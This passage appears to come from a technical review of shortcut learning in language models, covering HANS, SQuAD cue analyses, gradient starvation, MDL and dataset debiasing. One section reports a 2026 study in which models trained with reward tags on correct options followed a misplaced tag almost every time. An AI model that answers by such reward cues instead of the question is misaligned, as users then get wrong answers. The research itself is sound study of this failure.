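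A contrast set can show that a model misunderstands some cases, but a good score does not prove that it understands the rest, because nobody can write every small variation of an item. Gardner and colleagues note that other test sets have the same limitation.

### Later models on the same tests

Models improved faster on HANS than on the symmetric fact-checking test. In Joshi and colleagues' experiment, BERT-base got 12.9% of HANS's non-entailed pairs right, and RoBERTa-large got 56.2%. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) reports that an ordinarily trained BERT scored 85.6% on FEVER's development set but 55.1% on the symmetric test, almost the same pattern as in the original study.

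*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) tested GPT-4, which had no special training for the task, on examples of the three HANS rules. Each rule has two scores:

| Rule | GPT-4, direct answer | GPT-4, step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 96.7% and 100.0% | 94.0% and 100.0% |
| Subsequence | 95.8% and 73.5% | 98.0% and 61.3% |
| Constituent | 96.7% and 80.0% | 96.0% and 94.0% |

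Even the lowest of these figures is far above BERT's scores on the non-entailed pairs, and simple word overlap no longer caused many errors. Step-by-step reasoning helped with grammatical units but lowered the subsequence score, which was already weaker. On a separate test of negation, GPT-4 got only 54.3% right, compared with 85.6% on ordinary MNLI items. GPT-4 is an old model, so its remaining errors are poor evidence about current models.

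### Splitting SQuAD by seven cues

New test items can introduce difficulties of their own, as HANS's unusual grammar does. *Think Twice* (Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by sorting existing SQuAD validation questions into two groups according to a cue. For example, the answer is close to a word from the question in one group and further away in the other. A model that relies on closeness should do better on the first group.

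They draw 800 questions from each group 100 times, calculate exact match for each draw and discard the extreme results. The gap is the distance between the lower end of the better group's range and the upper end of the worse group's range, or zero if the ranges overlap. This measure is cautious, but they also choose the dividing line between the groups that makes the gap as large as possible.

Mikula and colleagues calculated the same gap for humans by scoring one person's reference answers against another's.

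| Cue used to divide the questions | BERT-Base | RoBERTa-Large | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 12.5 | 10.9 | 13.6 |
| Distance between the answer and the nearest question word | 8.6 | 4.8 | 0.3 |
| Keywords shared by question and answer | 2.6 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Number of entities of the expected type in the passage | 2.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Number of words shared by question and passage | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
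| Answer before or after the question's subject | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Sentence that contains the answer | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

BERT's largest gap, 12.5 points between short and long answers, is no sign of a shortcut, because the human gap is 13.6 points. People disagree more about long answers, probably because a long answer could start or end in more places. BERT also loses 8.6 points when the answer is far from the question's words, while people do almost equally well whether it is near or far. This gap is better evidence of a shortcut, and it is what one would expect from context matching.

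For type matching, the cue is the number of candidates, meaning entities of the expected type. BERT-Base scored 2.5 points lower when there were more candidates, but RoBERTa-Large's gap was only 0.9 points, barely larger than the human gap. By this measure, the stronger model did not depend noticeably on having few candidates. It might still be misled by distractors like AddSent's, which are rare in ordinary SQuAD passages. The zero in the last row agrees with Ko and colleagues' result for BERT trained on all of SQuAD.

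A model that never trained on SQuAD can also have a gap. T0, which learned many other tasks from instructions, had an average gap of 5.1 points, larger than BERT-Base's 4.0. T0 could have learned similar cues elsewhere, or the questions in its weaker groups could be harder for it. Flan-T5-Large, which trained on SQuAD among many other tasks, had an average gap of 2.3, almost the same as the human average of 2.2.

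### Better scores elsewhere, with more reliance on cues

Researchers often judge whether a model has overcome shortcuts by testing it on other datasets. Mikula and colleagues checked whether models that rely less on a shortcut also score higher on other datasets. They trained BERT-Base on SQuAD with three debiasing methods, applying each method to one of six cues at a time. They then measured the gap for that cue and the F1 score on AdversarialQA, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. The table shows averages over the six cues.

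| Training | Gap for the targeted cue | Change in F1 on other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.7 | – |
| Repeating examples from the smaller group | 2.9 | −0.45 |
| Learning alongside a model that exploits the cue | 2.3 | −5.31 |
| Lowering confidence on examples that the cue solves | 4.6 | +2.33 |

The method that reduced the gap most did worst on the other datasets, and the one that hardly changed the gap did best. Sometimes reliance on a cue grew even as other scores improved. When the last method targeted the distance between question words and the answer, F1 rose by an average of 2.8 points on the other datasets, and by 7.5 on Natural Questions, but the gap grew from 8.6 to 9.7. When it targeted words shared by the question and passage, F1 rose by 1.5 points and the gap grew from 1.0 to 1.9.

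One explanation is that the other datasets contain the same cues. To test this, Mikula and colleagues trained RoBERTa-Large on each dataset and measured its gaps on SQuAD's questions. The model trained on TriviaQA had an average gap of 9.0 points, compared with 2.8 for the one trained on SQuAD. The model trained on Natural Questions had a gap of 5.4 points for the number of entities of the expected type, six times that of the SQuAD model. This fits Sen and Saffari's result that BERT trained on Natural Questions could often find the answer from the question's first word. A model that learns such cues from one dataset may therefore score higher on another by using them. The model trained on AdversarialQA, whose questions people wrote to make a trained system answer wrongly, had the smallest average gap, 2.3 points.

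Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, compared ten models trained on SQuAD, half of them popular downloads and half their own. They ranked the models by exact match on several datasets, and again by their average loss of accuracy on SQuAD questions where one of five cues did not help. Kendall's correlation between two rankings is the share of model pairs in the same order in both, minus the share in the opposite order.

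| Dataset used to rank the models by accuracy | Correlation with the ranking by low reliance on cues |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 |
| SQuAD's own validation set | 0.70 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 |
| Natural Questions | 0.09 |

Ten models form 45 pairs. If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.81 means that about 90% of the pairs are in the same order, while 0.09 means about 55%, hardly better than chance. Scores on Natural Questions were therefore almost useless for finding the models that rely least on cues, and the ordinary in-distribution test was much better. Another table in the paper gives 0.87 for TriviaQA, which would not change this conclusion.

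With so few models, small differences in the table mean little. The difference between TriviaQA and SQuAD comes from only two or three pairs. The high correlations could also have a simpler cause than sensitivity to shortcuts. Larger models with more pretraining tend to do better on everything, so they would have high scores on most datasets and small gaps on SQuAD even if neither affected the other.

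TriviaQA was a useful test set but not good training data. When trained on TriviaQA, RoBERTa-Large lost an average of 15.3% of its accuracy where cues did not help, compared with 3.2% when trained on SQuAD. Štefánik and colleagues looked for properties that would explain which datasets make good tests. They suspect that scores on SearchQA and Natural Questions depend mainly on how well a model handles those datasets' unusual formatting, such as markers between sections of the text.

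A model's score on any of the datasets was a poor guide to how much it relied on type matching. Štefánik and colleagues measured this cue by whether the answer is the first entity in the passage that fits the question word. The correlation between score and reliance on the cue was 0.42 for TriviaQA, 0.49 for SQuAD and 0.54 for NewsQA, the highest of any dataset. Testing directly whether a model picks the first entity that fits is therefore more reliable than inferring it from the model's score on another dataset.

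## Why training settles on a shortcut

A shortcut and the intended rule fit the training data equally well wherever they agree, but most datasets also contain exceptions that only the intended rule gets right. MNLI contains exceptions to the lexical overlap rule, yet BERT followed that rule on most of HANS. Extra training examples could teach it not to, so the exceptions in ordinary data evidently have too little influence on training, and a very small model is enough to show why.

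### An easy cue and a perfect feature

In a simple example, a logistic regression model predicts a label $y$, either +1 or −1, from two features. The first feature always equals the label. The second is a cue that is ten times as large but has the label's sign in only 90% of examples. The cue's size makes it easy to learn, because a small change in its weight has a large effect on the model's output. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) analyzes tasks of this form.

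Let $u$ be the amount that the perfect feature contributes to the model's score, and $b$ the amount that the cue contributes. The margin $m$ measures how strongly the score favors the right label. It is $u+b$ when the cue is right and $u-b$ when the cue is wrong. The cross-entropy loss on one example is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, and its slope has the size

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}},$$

which is also the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. An example therefore affects the weights only to the extent that the model is still unsure or wrong about it.

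Write $q_+$ for this probability on examples where the cue is right and $q_-$ for the exceptions. A small step of gradient descent changes the two contributions in proportion to

$$\Delta u \propto 0.9\,q_+ + 0.1\,q_-,\qquad \Delta b \propto 100\,(0.9\,q_+ - 0.1\,q_-).$$

The factor of 100 appears because the cue's size multiplies both the gradient and the score. At the start of training, both probabilities are 0.5, so $u$ grows at a rate of 0.5 and the cue's contribution, $b$, grows at a rate of 40, which is 80 times as fast.

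The cue's weight stops growing when $0.9\,q_+ = 0.1\,q_-$. If the perfect feature still has almost no weight by then, this happens at $q_+=0.1$ and $q_-=0.9$, where the model's confidence in the cue matches the cue's 90% accuracy. The rate for the perfect feature is then $0.09+0.09=0.18$, down from 0.5. For a cue that is right with probability $p$, the rate at this point is $2p(1-p)$, so a cue that is right 99% of the time would reduce it to about 0.02. The rate falls because the exceptions, which the model gets confidently wrong, are too few to make up for the signal lost on the other examples.

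In this task the perfect feature does win in the end. Nagarajan and colleagues point out that the classifier that training approaches gives the cue no weight at all. But it gets there very slowly, because the gradients shrink as the model becomes more confident. Late in training, after time $t$, the ratio of the two contributions is roughly

$$\frac{b}{u}\approx\frac{\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}{2\ln t}.$$

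Halving this ratio requires squaring the training time. By then the model classifies all the training examples correctly, but it could still fail on an example where the cue is stronger than in training and suggests the wrong label.

Nagarajan and colleagues checked that the same thing happens in neural networks. They took two copies of a set of images and added a cue that agreed with the label in one copy and conflicted with it in the other. They then duplicated the agreeing images until they outnumbered the conflicting ones ten to one. The duplicates contained nothing new and did not change the ideal boundary between the classes, yet networks trained on the enlarged set relied more on the cue.

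### Gradient starvation

The name for this loss of signal is gradient starvation. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term for the way frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave it a formal definition. If $s_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ in the data and $z_j^*$ is the trained network's response to feature $j$, then $i$ starves $j$ when

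$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)}<0.$$

Pezeshki et al. (2021) proved that when the same examples involve two features, making the stronger one even stronger leaves the network less responsive to the weaker one, even though the weaker one is as informative as before. They call this effect gradient starvation. The proof covers tasks with two classes and networks so wide that their output is nearly linear in their parameters.

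In a small demonstration, a network trained on two interlocking crescents of points learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the crescents were slightly farther apart, so that a straight line could just separate them, the network used only one coordinate. Training for longer, changing the architecture and applying standard regularization methods did not restore the curved boundary.

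Pezeshki and colleagues borrow an earlier paper's example of a network that learns from a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. Following the arrows does harm only because it leaves the network with no errors on the book's positions, and therefore no pressure to learn chess. They also note that gradient starvation can protect a network from overfitting when the dominant feature is just as reliable on new data, because the network ignores the weaker features.

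Their image experiments vary in how well they support this account. In one, a network sorted handwritten digits into low and high, and color agreed with the label in 80% to 90% of the training images. The network got only 23.7% right when the researchers reversed the colors in the test images. But they had also made a quarter of the labels wrong, so the digit's shape could predict at most 75% of them. Color was the better feature in training, so any good learner would have used it.

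In a second experiment, a network had to tell blond hair from dark in photos of celebrities. Hair color is visible, so the intended feature should predict the label almost perfectly, but only 0.85% of the training photos show blond men. The network's accuracy was 94.6% on average and 40.4% on its worst group.

### Memorizing the exceptions

Training for longer can fail to remove reliance on the cue, even though a slow but steady decline in that reliance would suggest it as a remedy. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show this in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. They used the same perfect feature and the same cue, which was ten times as large and right 90% of the time, but added 298 features of pure noise. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples and tested it on data where the cue was right only 10% of the time.

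After 50,000 passes through the data, the model got every training example right, with a loss of about $10^{-9}$, but it got fewer than 40% of the test examples right. It was right on about 90% of the test examples where the cue matched the correct label and about 30% of the others. It had used the cue for most of the training data and memorized the exceptions by their noise.

Even after a model classifies every training example correctly, larger margins still lower the cross-entropy loss. In the long run the weights approach the max-margin solution, the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. Using the cue takes little weight, because a feature ten times as large needs only a tenth of the weight to give the same margin. To fit the exceptions as well, the model can add a little of each exception's own noise pattern to its weights. With $d$ noise features, the match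 between a pattern and itself grows in proportion to $d$, while chance matches with other examples grow only as $\sqrt d$. The memorized patterns therefore correct the exceptions without disturbing the other training examples, but they don't help with new exceptions, which have different noise.

Puli and colleagues proved that the max-margin solution depends more on the cue than on the perfect feature when there are few enough exceptions, a large enough cue, and enough noise features. The model then classifies new exceptions less accurately than chance. This can happen even when the model has fewer parameters than examples. Their model had 300 parameters for 1,000 examples.

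They present this as an alternative to gradient starvation. Their data violate an assumption in the earlier theory, and they argue that a preference for easy features early in training does not explain why the model still hasn't learned a better feature by the end. Nagarajan and colleagues describe both a slow-gradient effect and a margin effect and conclude that no single mechanism accounts for all such failures, which seems the safer reading. In both accounts, the exceptions are too few to make learning the perfect feature worthwhile, but the accounts differ on whether the model keeps getting the exceptions wrong for a long time or memorizes them.

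Neither theory was worked out for language models, which are nonlinear and use more than two features. But Puli and colleagues found that training losses designed to keep margins similar across examples also improved a toxic-comment classifier's performance on the group where it did worst, which fits their explanation.

### Matched easy and hard questions from SQuAD

The evidence for reading comprehension comes from experiments that control which questions a shortcut can solve. In *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) made two versions of thousands of SQuAD questions, one that a shortcut solves and one that requires recognizing a paraphrase. They produced the paraphrases by machine translation from English to German to Chinese and back to English.

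| Shortcut | Challenging version | Shortcut version | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type matching | Reworded question; the passage has several candidates of the expected type | Same question, without the sentences that contain other candidates | 7,072 |
| Context matching | Reworded answer sentence | The reworded sentence and the original one, which shares most of the question's words | 8,514 |

One question in the first set asks when Luther graduated. The challenging passage gives the year he entered university and the year he received his master's degree, so a reader has to connect "graduate" with the degree. The shortcut passage gives only the year of the degree. In a hand check of 80 questions, 76 were answerable, and 30 of the 36 answerable challenging questions required recognizing the paraphrase.

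When Lai and colleagues trained BERT separately on the shortcut and challenging versions of each set, it learned the shortcut version more easily. In the type-matching set, it reached an F1 of 90 on the training questions after 250 steps with the shortcut version and 350 with the challenging one. They also limited how many of the 768 units in BERT's last layer could be used to select the answer. BERT needed 96 units to reach an F1 of 91 on shortcut questions, but 384 on challenging ones. The context-matching set showed the same pattern.

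In another experiment, they mixed the versions in different proportions, keeping the total number of questions fixed. BiDAF's F1 on challenging test questions from the type-matching set fell from 69 with no shortcut questions in training to 55 with 90% shortcut questions, while its score on shortcut questions changed little. BiDAF answered the Luther question correctly after training on challenging questions alone, but not when more than 70% of the training questions had a shortcut.

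BiDAF's scores on shortcut questions rose quickly in the first 300 training steps, and the gap between shortcut and challenging questions widened. When only 10% of the training questions were shortcut questions, the gap peaked at 27 points and then narrowed to 24 as BiDAF improved on the challenging ones. When 90% were shortcut questions, its score on challenging questions stayed almost level for the next 800 steps. Lai and colleagues suggest that BiDAF was still getting too few questions wrong to learn paraphrasing from them, which is what the logistic regression would predict.

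The gap is weak evidence of a shortcut, since removing the other candidates makes a question easier for any reader. The effect of the mixture is stronger evidence, but it could also arise because BiDAF trained on fewer challenging questions. When 90% of the training questions in the type-matching set are shortcut questions, only about 630 of the 6,306 are challenging. Comparing this BiDAF model with one trained on only those 630 questions would show how much harm the shortcut questions do.

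### Position, shared words or type

In *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa compared three shortcuts. The position shortcut works if the answer is in the first sentence of the passage. Word matching works if the answer is in the sentence that shares the longest run of words with the question. Type matching works if the answer is the only named entity of its type in the passage.

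In one experiment, BERT and RoBERTa trained only on questions that all three shortcuts solve, so nothing in the training data favored one shortcut over another. The models were then tested on questions that only one of the three solves. A model that had learned the position shortcut should do well on the questions that only position solves and badly on the rest.

BERT and RoBERTa learned to use answer position first. On both SQuAD and Natural Questions, they scored highest throughout training on questions that only position solves, and these scores rose sharply within the first several hundred steps. They also learned word matching and type matching, since they did better on questions that only one of these solves than on questions that none of the three shortcuts solves. RoBERTa did better than BERT on that last group, although the two have the same architecture, so pretraining makes a difference.

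The cue a model learns first can also differ from the one it ends up preferring. On two multiple-choice datasets, models first favored the option that shared the most words with the passage and question, but later relied more on a single word that happened to be associated with correct or incorrect options. The researchers suggest that pretrained models may already be able to compare words, but need hundreds of training steps to discover that one particular word is predictive.

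### Measuring how easy a shortcut is to learn

To put numbers on this, Shinoda and colleagues used minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits needed to send someone the answers to a set of questions if they already have the questions and passages. The sender and receiver train identical models on the answers sent so far, use them to predict the next batch, and then train again with that batch included. An answer to which the model gave probability $P$ costs $-\log_2 P$ bits, which is one bit at 50% and about ten bits at 0.1%. If $\theta_i$ is the model trained on the first $i$ batches, the total is

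$$L=\sum_i\ \sum_{n\,\in\,\text{batch } i+1}-\log_2 P_{\theta_i}(y_n\mid x_n).$$

When a model picks up a pattern from a few examples, the later answers take fewer bits to send, so a low total means that the data are easy to learn. The researchers calculated this total for sets of questions that only one shortcut solves, with 1,400 questions per set for SQuAD and 4,000 for Natural Questions. The table gives the totals in kilobits.

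| Shortcut that works | SQuAD, BERT | SQuAD, RoBERTa | Natural Questions, BERT | Natural Questions, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 4.65 | 4.22 | 6.28 | 5.37 |
| Word matching | 4.94 | 3.73 | 12.24 | 9.08 |
| Type matching | 5.75 | 4.52 | 11.76 | 8.83 |

For BERT on SQuAD, this comes to 3.3 bits per question for position, 3.5 for word matching and 4.1 for type matching. The difference between the first two is small, and for RoBERTa, word matching was the easiest. On Natural Questions, position was by far the easiest for both models. The sets contain different questions, so the figures also reflect how hard those questions are in other ways. For example, where only type matching works, the sentence containing the answer is not the one that best matches the question's wording, which could make the answer harder to find by any method.

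### Does this contradict the evidence for type matching?

Type matching was the hardest of the three shortcuts for BERT to learn from SQuAD, yet Weissenborn and colleagues had concluded that SQuAD models mostly follow a heuristic based on the expected answer type. The two findings are not directly comparable because the heuristic combined type with nearby question words, whereas this experiment tests each separately. The experiment also counts type matching as working only when the answer is a named entity and the only candidate in the passage, so it leaves out much of what the combined heuristic can do.

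Position alone also does not determine the answer. A model that has learned to look in the first sentence still has to choose among the many possible spans there. It may well choose by answer type, since a passage with three dates can have just one in its first sentence. A high score on position-only questions could therefore partly reflect type matching within that sentence.

Finally, every answer in these training sets was in the first sentence, while only about a third of answers are in the full SQuAD training set. The experiment shows which cue BERT learns most easily when all three are perfectly reliable, but in ordinary SQuAD some cues are more reliable than others.

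### How many counterexamples it takes

Shinoda and colleagues also trained BERT on sets of 5,000 SQuAD questions, varying the share of anti-shortcut examples for one shortcut at a time. When a set had no anti-shortcut examples, BERT did much better on questions that the shortcut solves than on the rest. For the position shortcut, this gap closed when 70% of the training questions had their answer outside the first sentence. For word matching and type matching, a gap remained at almost every share they tried.

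The figure for position fits the earlier result that BERT, after training on all of SQuAD, does equally well whether or not the answer is in the first sentence. In SQuAD, 68% of answers are outside the first sentence. The remaining gaps are harder to interpret because a question with several candidates of the right type may be harder even for a model that does not rely on type, so equal scores may be the wrong target.

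Shinoda and colleagues conclude from these results that the easier a shortcut is to learn, the fewer anti-shortcut examples a model needs. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) reports nearly the opposite. It also uses MDL to measure how easily a model can extract a feature from its input, and compares a cue with the feature that determines the label. The easier the cue was to extract relative to that feature, the more counterexamples the model needed.

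Their first experiment used sequences of ten numbers, and the cue was whether the sequence contained a 2. When the label depended on whether the sequence contained a 1, which is just as easy to detect, a small network learned the right rule even though only 0.1% of the training data contradicted the cue. But when the label depended on whether the first and last numbers were equal, the network kept making errors even with a large share of the data contradicting the cue.

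They repeated this with language models that had to judge whether sentences were grammatical. In one task, the word "ever" is acceptable only within the scope of a negation, and the cue is whether the sentence contains a negation at all:

| Sentence | Contains a negation | Grammatical |
|---|---|---|
| No student who was wrong ever resigned. | Yes | Yes |
| The student who was not wrong ever resigned. | Yes | No |

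Lovering and colleagues measured the smallest share of counterexamples that a model needed to become almost perfect on each of 20 such tasks. This share tended to be smaller when the right feature was easier to extract relative to the cue, with a rank correlation of −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5, another pretrained model. When the right feature was easier to extract than the cue, models used it even if the training data contained no counterexamples. The researchers say they have not shown that the relationship is causal. To do so, they would need to change how easily a model extracts a feature and then observe what it learns.

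The two studies may disagree because they measure success differently. Lovering and colleagues asked when a model gets nearly everything right, while Shinoda and colleagues asked when two groups of questions get the same score. If the anti-shortcut questions for word and type matching are harder anyway, equalizing the scores would require more of them, regardless of how easily a model learns the shortcut. The SQuAD comparison also covers only three shortcuts.

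Lovering and colleagues' result could explain why BERT fails on HANS. BERT can tell subjects from objects, but word overlap is probably easier to extract, and MNLI has few counterexamples that would lead training to favor the harder feature.

### A tag that is always right

A model can also learn to solve a task and still follow a cue whenever one is present. Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, trained three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 8,000 multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA. Every training answer was correct, but "(Reward: 5)" always appeared after the correct option and "(Reward: 0)" after the others. These tags stand in for scores and quality ratings that training data may contain.

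When the researchers moved the high score to a wrong option, the models chose that option on 97% to 100% of questions. Models trained without tags chose it on 12% to 16% of questions in the main comparison and on up to 32% in other runs. The word's meaning hardly mattered in training, since "Florp" worked as well as "Reward". With the tags removed, the models still averaged 72% to 78% accuracy, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. Telling two of the models to ignore the tags made almost no difference.

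The tag's reliability in training mattered a great deal. Jia and Wu trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, on the science questions of ARC-Challenge, with these results:

| Training questions with the tag on the correct option | Accuracy without tags | Follows a misplaced tag |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.0% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 86.0% | 94.6% |

A tag that is right half the time is still a useful cue when there are several options, but following it gives the wrong answer on many training questions. If the tag is always right, training never penalizes following it. On math problems, following the tag became common only when it was right roughly 90% of the time.

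Accuracy without tags also fell on the math problems, from 81–87% after training with a tag that was right half the time to 32–41% after training with a perfect one. This would be expected if the models could rely on the tag during training and so learned less arithmetic. However, Jia and Wu do not offer a causal explanation, because the math and CommonsenseQA experiments used different prompts and training settings. They also only hypothesize that models use the tag because it is the simpler rule, since they did not measure how complex either rule is.

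The habit of following tags may partly predate training on tagged questions. A version of Qwen3 trained only on general instructions, with no tagged questions, followed the misplaced tag on 59.7% of questions. A reader who knows nothing about the tags might also take a high score as a hint. The CommonsenseQA models may therefore differ partly because training without tags taught models to rely on the question, while training with tags gave them no reason to stop using the score as a hint.

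## Changing the data or the training to reduce reliance on cues

If a model learns a shortcut because too few training examples contradict it, researchers can address this by changing the examples or by changing how much the model learns from each one. Both approaches are called debiasing. The simplest way to change the data is to delete examples, while other methods rewrite existing examples or add new ones.

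### Filtering out predictable examples

Deleting easy examples can create new cues, as with the word "no" in SNLI. AFLite, an algorithm introduced with the commonsense puzzles of *WinoGrande* (2019), avoids this by filtering in rounds. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, applied it to SNLI:

1. Train RoBERTa on a tenth of the data, set that tenth aside, and use the trained model to turn each remaining example into a list of numbers.
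2. Split the remaining examples at random, train a simple linear classifier on one part and let it predict the labels of the other. Repeat this with many random splits.
3. Give each example a predictability score, which is the share of these predictions that were right.
4. Delete the examples with the highest scores, up to a fixed number per round, as long as their scores exceed a threshold.
5. Start again from step 2 with what is left, until too few examples exceed the threshold or the dataset reaches its target size.

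If the first round turns "no" into a cue for neutral, the classifiers in the second round will learn this cue without anyone having to identify it, and the neutral examples with "no" will become predictable in turn.

Le Bras and colleagues kept 182,000 of SNLI's 550,000 training pairs and trained RoBERTa-large on them. The table shows the model's accuracy on HANS's non-entailed pairs.

| Training data | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
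|---|---|---|---|
| All of SNLI | 88.4% | 28.2% | 21.7% |
| Random sample of 182,000 | 56.6% | 19.6% | 13.8% |
| Filtered, 182,000 | 94.1% | 46.3% | 38.5% |

Training on the filtered data gave better results than training on three times as much unfiltered data, although the constituent score varied widely between training runs. Filtering made little difference on a set of diagnostic NLI questions covering topics such as logic and world knowledge.

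They also filtered more strictly, down to 92,000 training pairs, and filtered the test items in the same way. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 62.6%, and a hypothesis-only version fell from 72.0% to 48.5%. The 30-point drop may overstate how much of RoBERTa's original score came from cues, because the algorithm deletes whatever RoBERTa's representations make easy, and Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that this may include genuinely easy examples. Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%. They calculated it from SNLI's original five labels per item, so the drop means that annotators disagreed more often on the filtered items.

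Liu and colleagues tried a blunter filter that deletes every SNLI training pair whose hypothesis contains a telltale pattern. The stricter the filter, the weaker a pattern can be and still count. These are the results for ESIM:

| Share of training pairs kept | All test items | Easy items | Hard items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 87.6% | 97.6% | 68.2% |
| 67.4% | 86.2% | 92.1% | 70.9% |
| 43.8% | 83.8% | 88.2% | 68.8% |
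| 19.8% | 78.6% | 79.4% | 63.6% |
| 4.0% | 65.3% | 62.5% | 53.8% |

Mild filtering raised the score on hard items by 2.7 points. Strict filtering closed most of the gap between easy and hard items, but only because the score on easy items fell sharply. Training on a random 4% sample gave an even lower score on hard items (48.9%), so the examples that strict filtering kept were more useful than average, but there were too few of them.

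### Rewriting examples so that the label changes

Instead of deleting examples that agree with a cue, one can add examples that don't. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid workers to edit SNLI pairs just enough to make a different label correct. One group changed the premise and another changed the hypothesis:

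| Version | Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | An elderly woman in a crowd pushing a wheelchair. | There is an elderly woman in a crowd. | Entailment |
| Premise edited | An elderly person in a crowd pushing a wheelchair. | There is an elderly woman in a crowd. | Neutral |
| Original | Students are inside of a lecture hall. | Students are indoors. | Entailment |
| Hypothesis edited | Students are inside of a lecture hall. | Students are on the soccer field. | Contradiction |

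Each original pair received four rewrites. Two changed the premise and two changed the hypothesis, in each case to produce the two other labels. The original hypothesis therefore appears once with each of the three labels, and its label can't be predicted from its wording alone. A hypothesis-only network trained on 8,300 such pairs got 44.0% of SNLI's test items right, compared with 60.2% after training on the same number of ordinary pairs.

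BERT, trained on complete pairs, gained most where the premise had changed:

| Training data | Ordinary SNLI test | Edited premises | Edited hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,300 ordinary pairs | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 8,300 pairs, originals and rewrites | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| 500,000 ordinary pairs | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

The gain of 20 points on edited premises came with a loss of about four points on the ordinary test. Even training on 60 times as much ordinary data did not close the gap on edited premises, though it did on edited hypotheses.

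The same kind of worker, following the same instructions, produced both the edited test items and the edited training items, so some of the gain may come from training on similar edits. Kaushik and colleagues have better evidence for film reviews, which they rewrote to change positive reviews to negative and negative reviews to positive. After training on 3,400 original and rewritten reviews, BERT labeled 85.1% of Amazon product reviews correctly, compared with 80.0% after training on 3,400 original reviews. Its accuracy also improved on Twitter posts and Yelp reviews. They did not run a comparable test on other NLI datasets.

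The main objection to the method concerns the edits. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, argue that small edits lead to simplistic changes. They had a language model write looser variations on film reviews, and in some settings these worked better as training data than the hand-made ones. Edits can also leave detectable traces. BERT could tell original film reviews from rewritten ones 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, though for NLI pairs it did hardly better than always giving the most common answer.

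Rewriting is also slow. Workers needed about four minutes per NLI sentence and five per film review, and the study cost $10,778. Christopher Jaimes's December 2025 study of SNLI, which found "nobody is" only in contradictions, uses a language model to do the rewriting. As Ravuru and Srivastava describe it, the method finds word pairs that point to a label, then generates new premises that change that label. Text from language models has strong wording patterns of its own, as GPT-4's SNLI hypotheses showed. Rewriting only the premise keeps those patterns out of the hypothesis, but a model could still learn to recognize a generated premise.

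### Questions written to defeat a model

A third way to get examples that contradict cues is to collect questions that a trained model answers incorrectly. A worker writes a question about a passage, the model answers immediately, and the worker tries again if the answer is right. Bartolo and colleagues built the reading-comprehension dataset AdversarialQA this way in 2020. According to Ho and colleagues, the Dynabench platform later supported the same procedure for four language tasks.

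Question writers who see when a model fails can exploit weaknesses that no researcher has listed. The results are promising on SQuAD's known cues. Of the models that Mikula and colleagues trained on different datasets, the one trained on AdversarialQA had the smallest gaps. But the resulting data also depends on the model in the loop, because questions it answers well become rare, whether or not it used a shortcut, and the remaining questions are concentrated on its particular weaknesses.

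Adversarial and ordinary datasets usually differ in their writers and passages as well, so comparing them doesn't settle whether adversarial collection works. In 2021 Divyansh Kaushik and colleagues therefore randomly assigned workers to write either questions that fool a model or ordinary ones. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial datasets but worse on a varied collection of other question-answering datasets. This is a serious objection to using adversarial questions as the main training data, but a less serious one to using them as a test.

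### Can balancing remove every cue?

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, treat filtering and adding examples as two ways of balancing a dataset, and argue that neither can remove all cues without also removing what the data should teach.

They accept Gardner and colleagues' premise that any single word can mislead in some context, and therefore count every correlation between a word and a label as spurious.

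Second, the same is true of combinations of words. Take a training set of four reviews:

| Review | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | Positive |
| very bad | Negative |
| not good | Negative |
| not bad | Positive |

Every word occurs once with each label, so the set is balanced for single words. A model can still memorize that "very good" is positive, and it will then get "not very good" wrong. If single words need balancing, then by the same reasoning so do pairs of words, and then longer phrases.

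Third, this process has no natural stopping point. If no combination of words up to the length of the longest text in the dataset predicts the label, then the complete text doesn't predict it either, and a model has nothing left to learn.

Fourth, even if balancing could be stopped at a point that removed all the harmful correlations and kept enough signal, doing so might not be desirable. Someone who asks who the president of the United States is, without further context, wants the name of the current one. The right answer would be different in a conversation about 2019 or about the television series *The West Wing*. Schwartz and Stanovsky regard such default assumptions as central to understanding language, and balancing would remove them along with the artifacts.

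They also point out that researchers built several datasets with filters like AFLite's, and larger models practically solved them within a year or two. For example, accuracy rose from 47% to 93% on HellaSwag and from 79% to 90% on WinoGrande.

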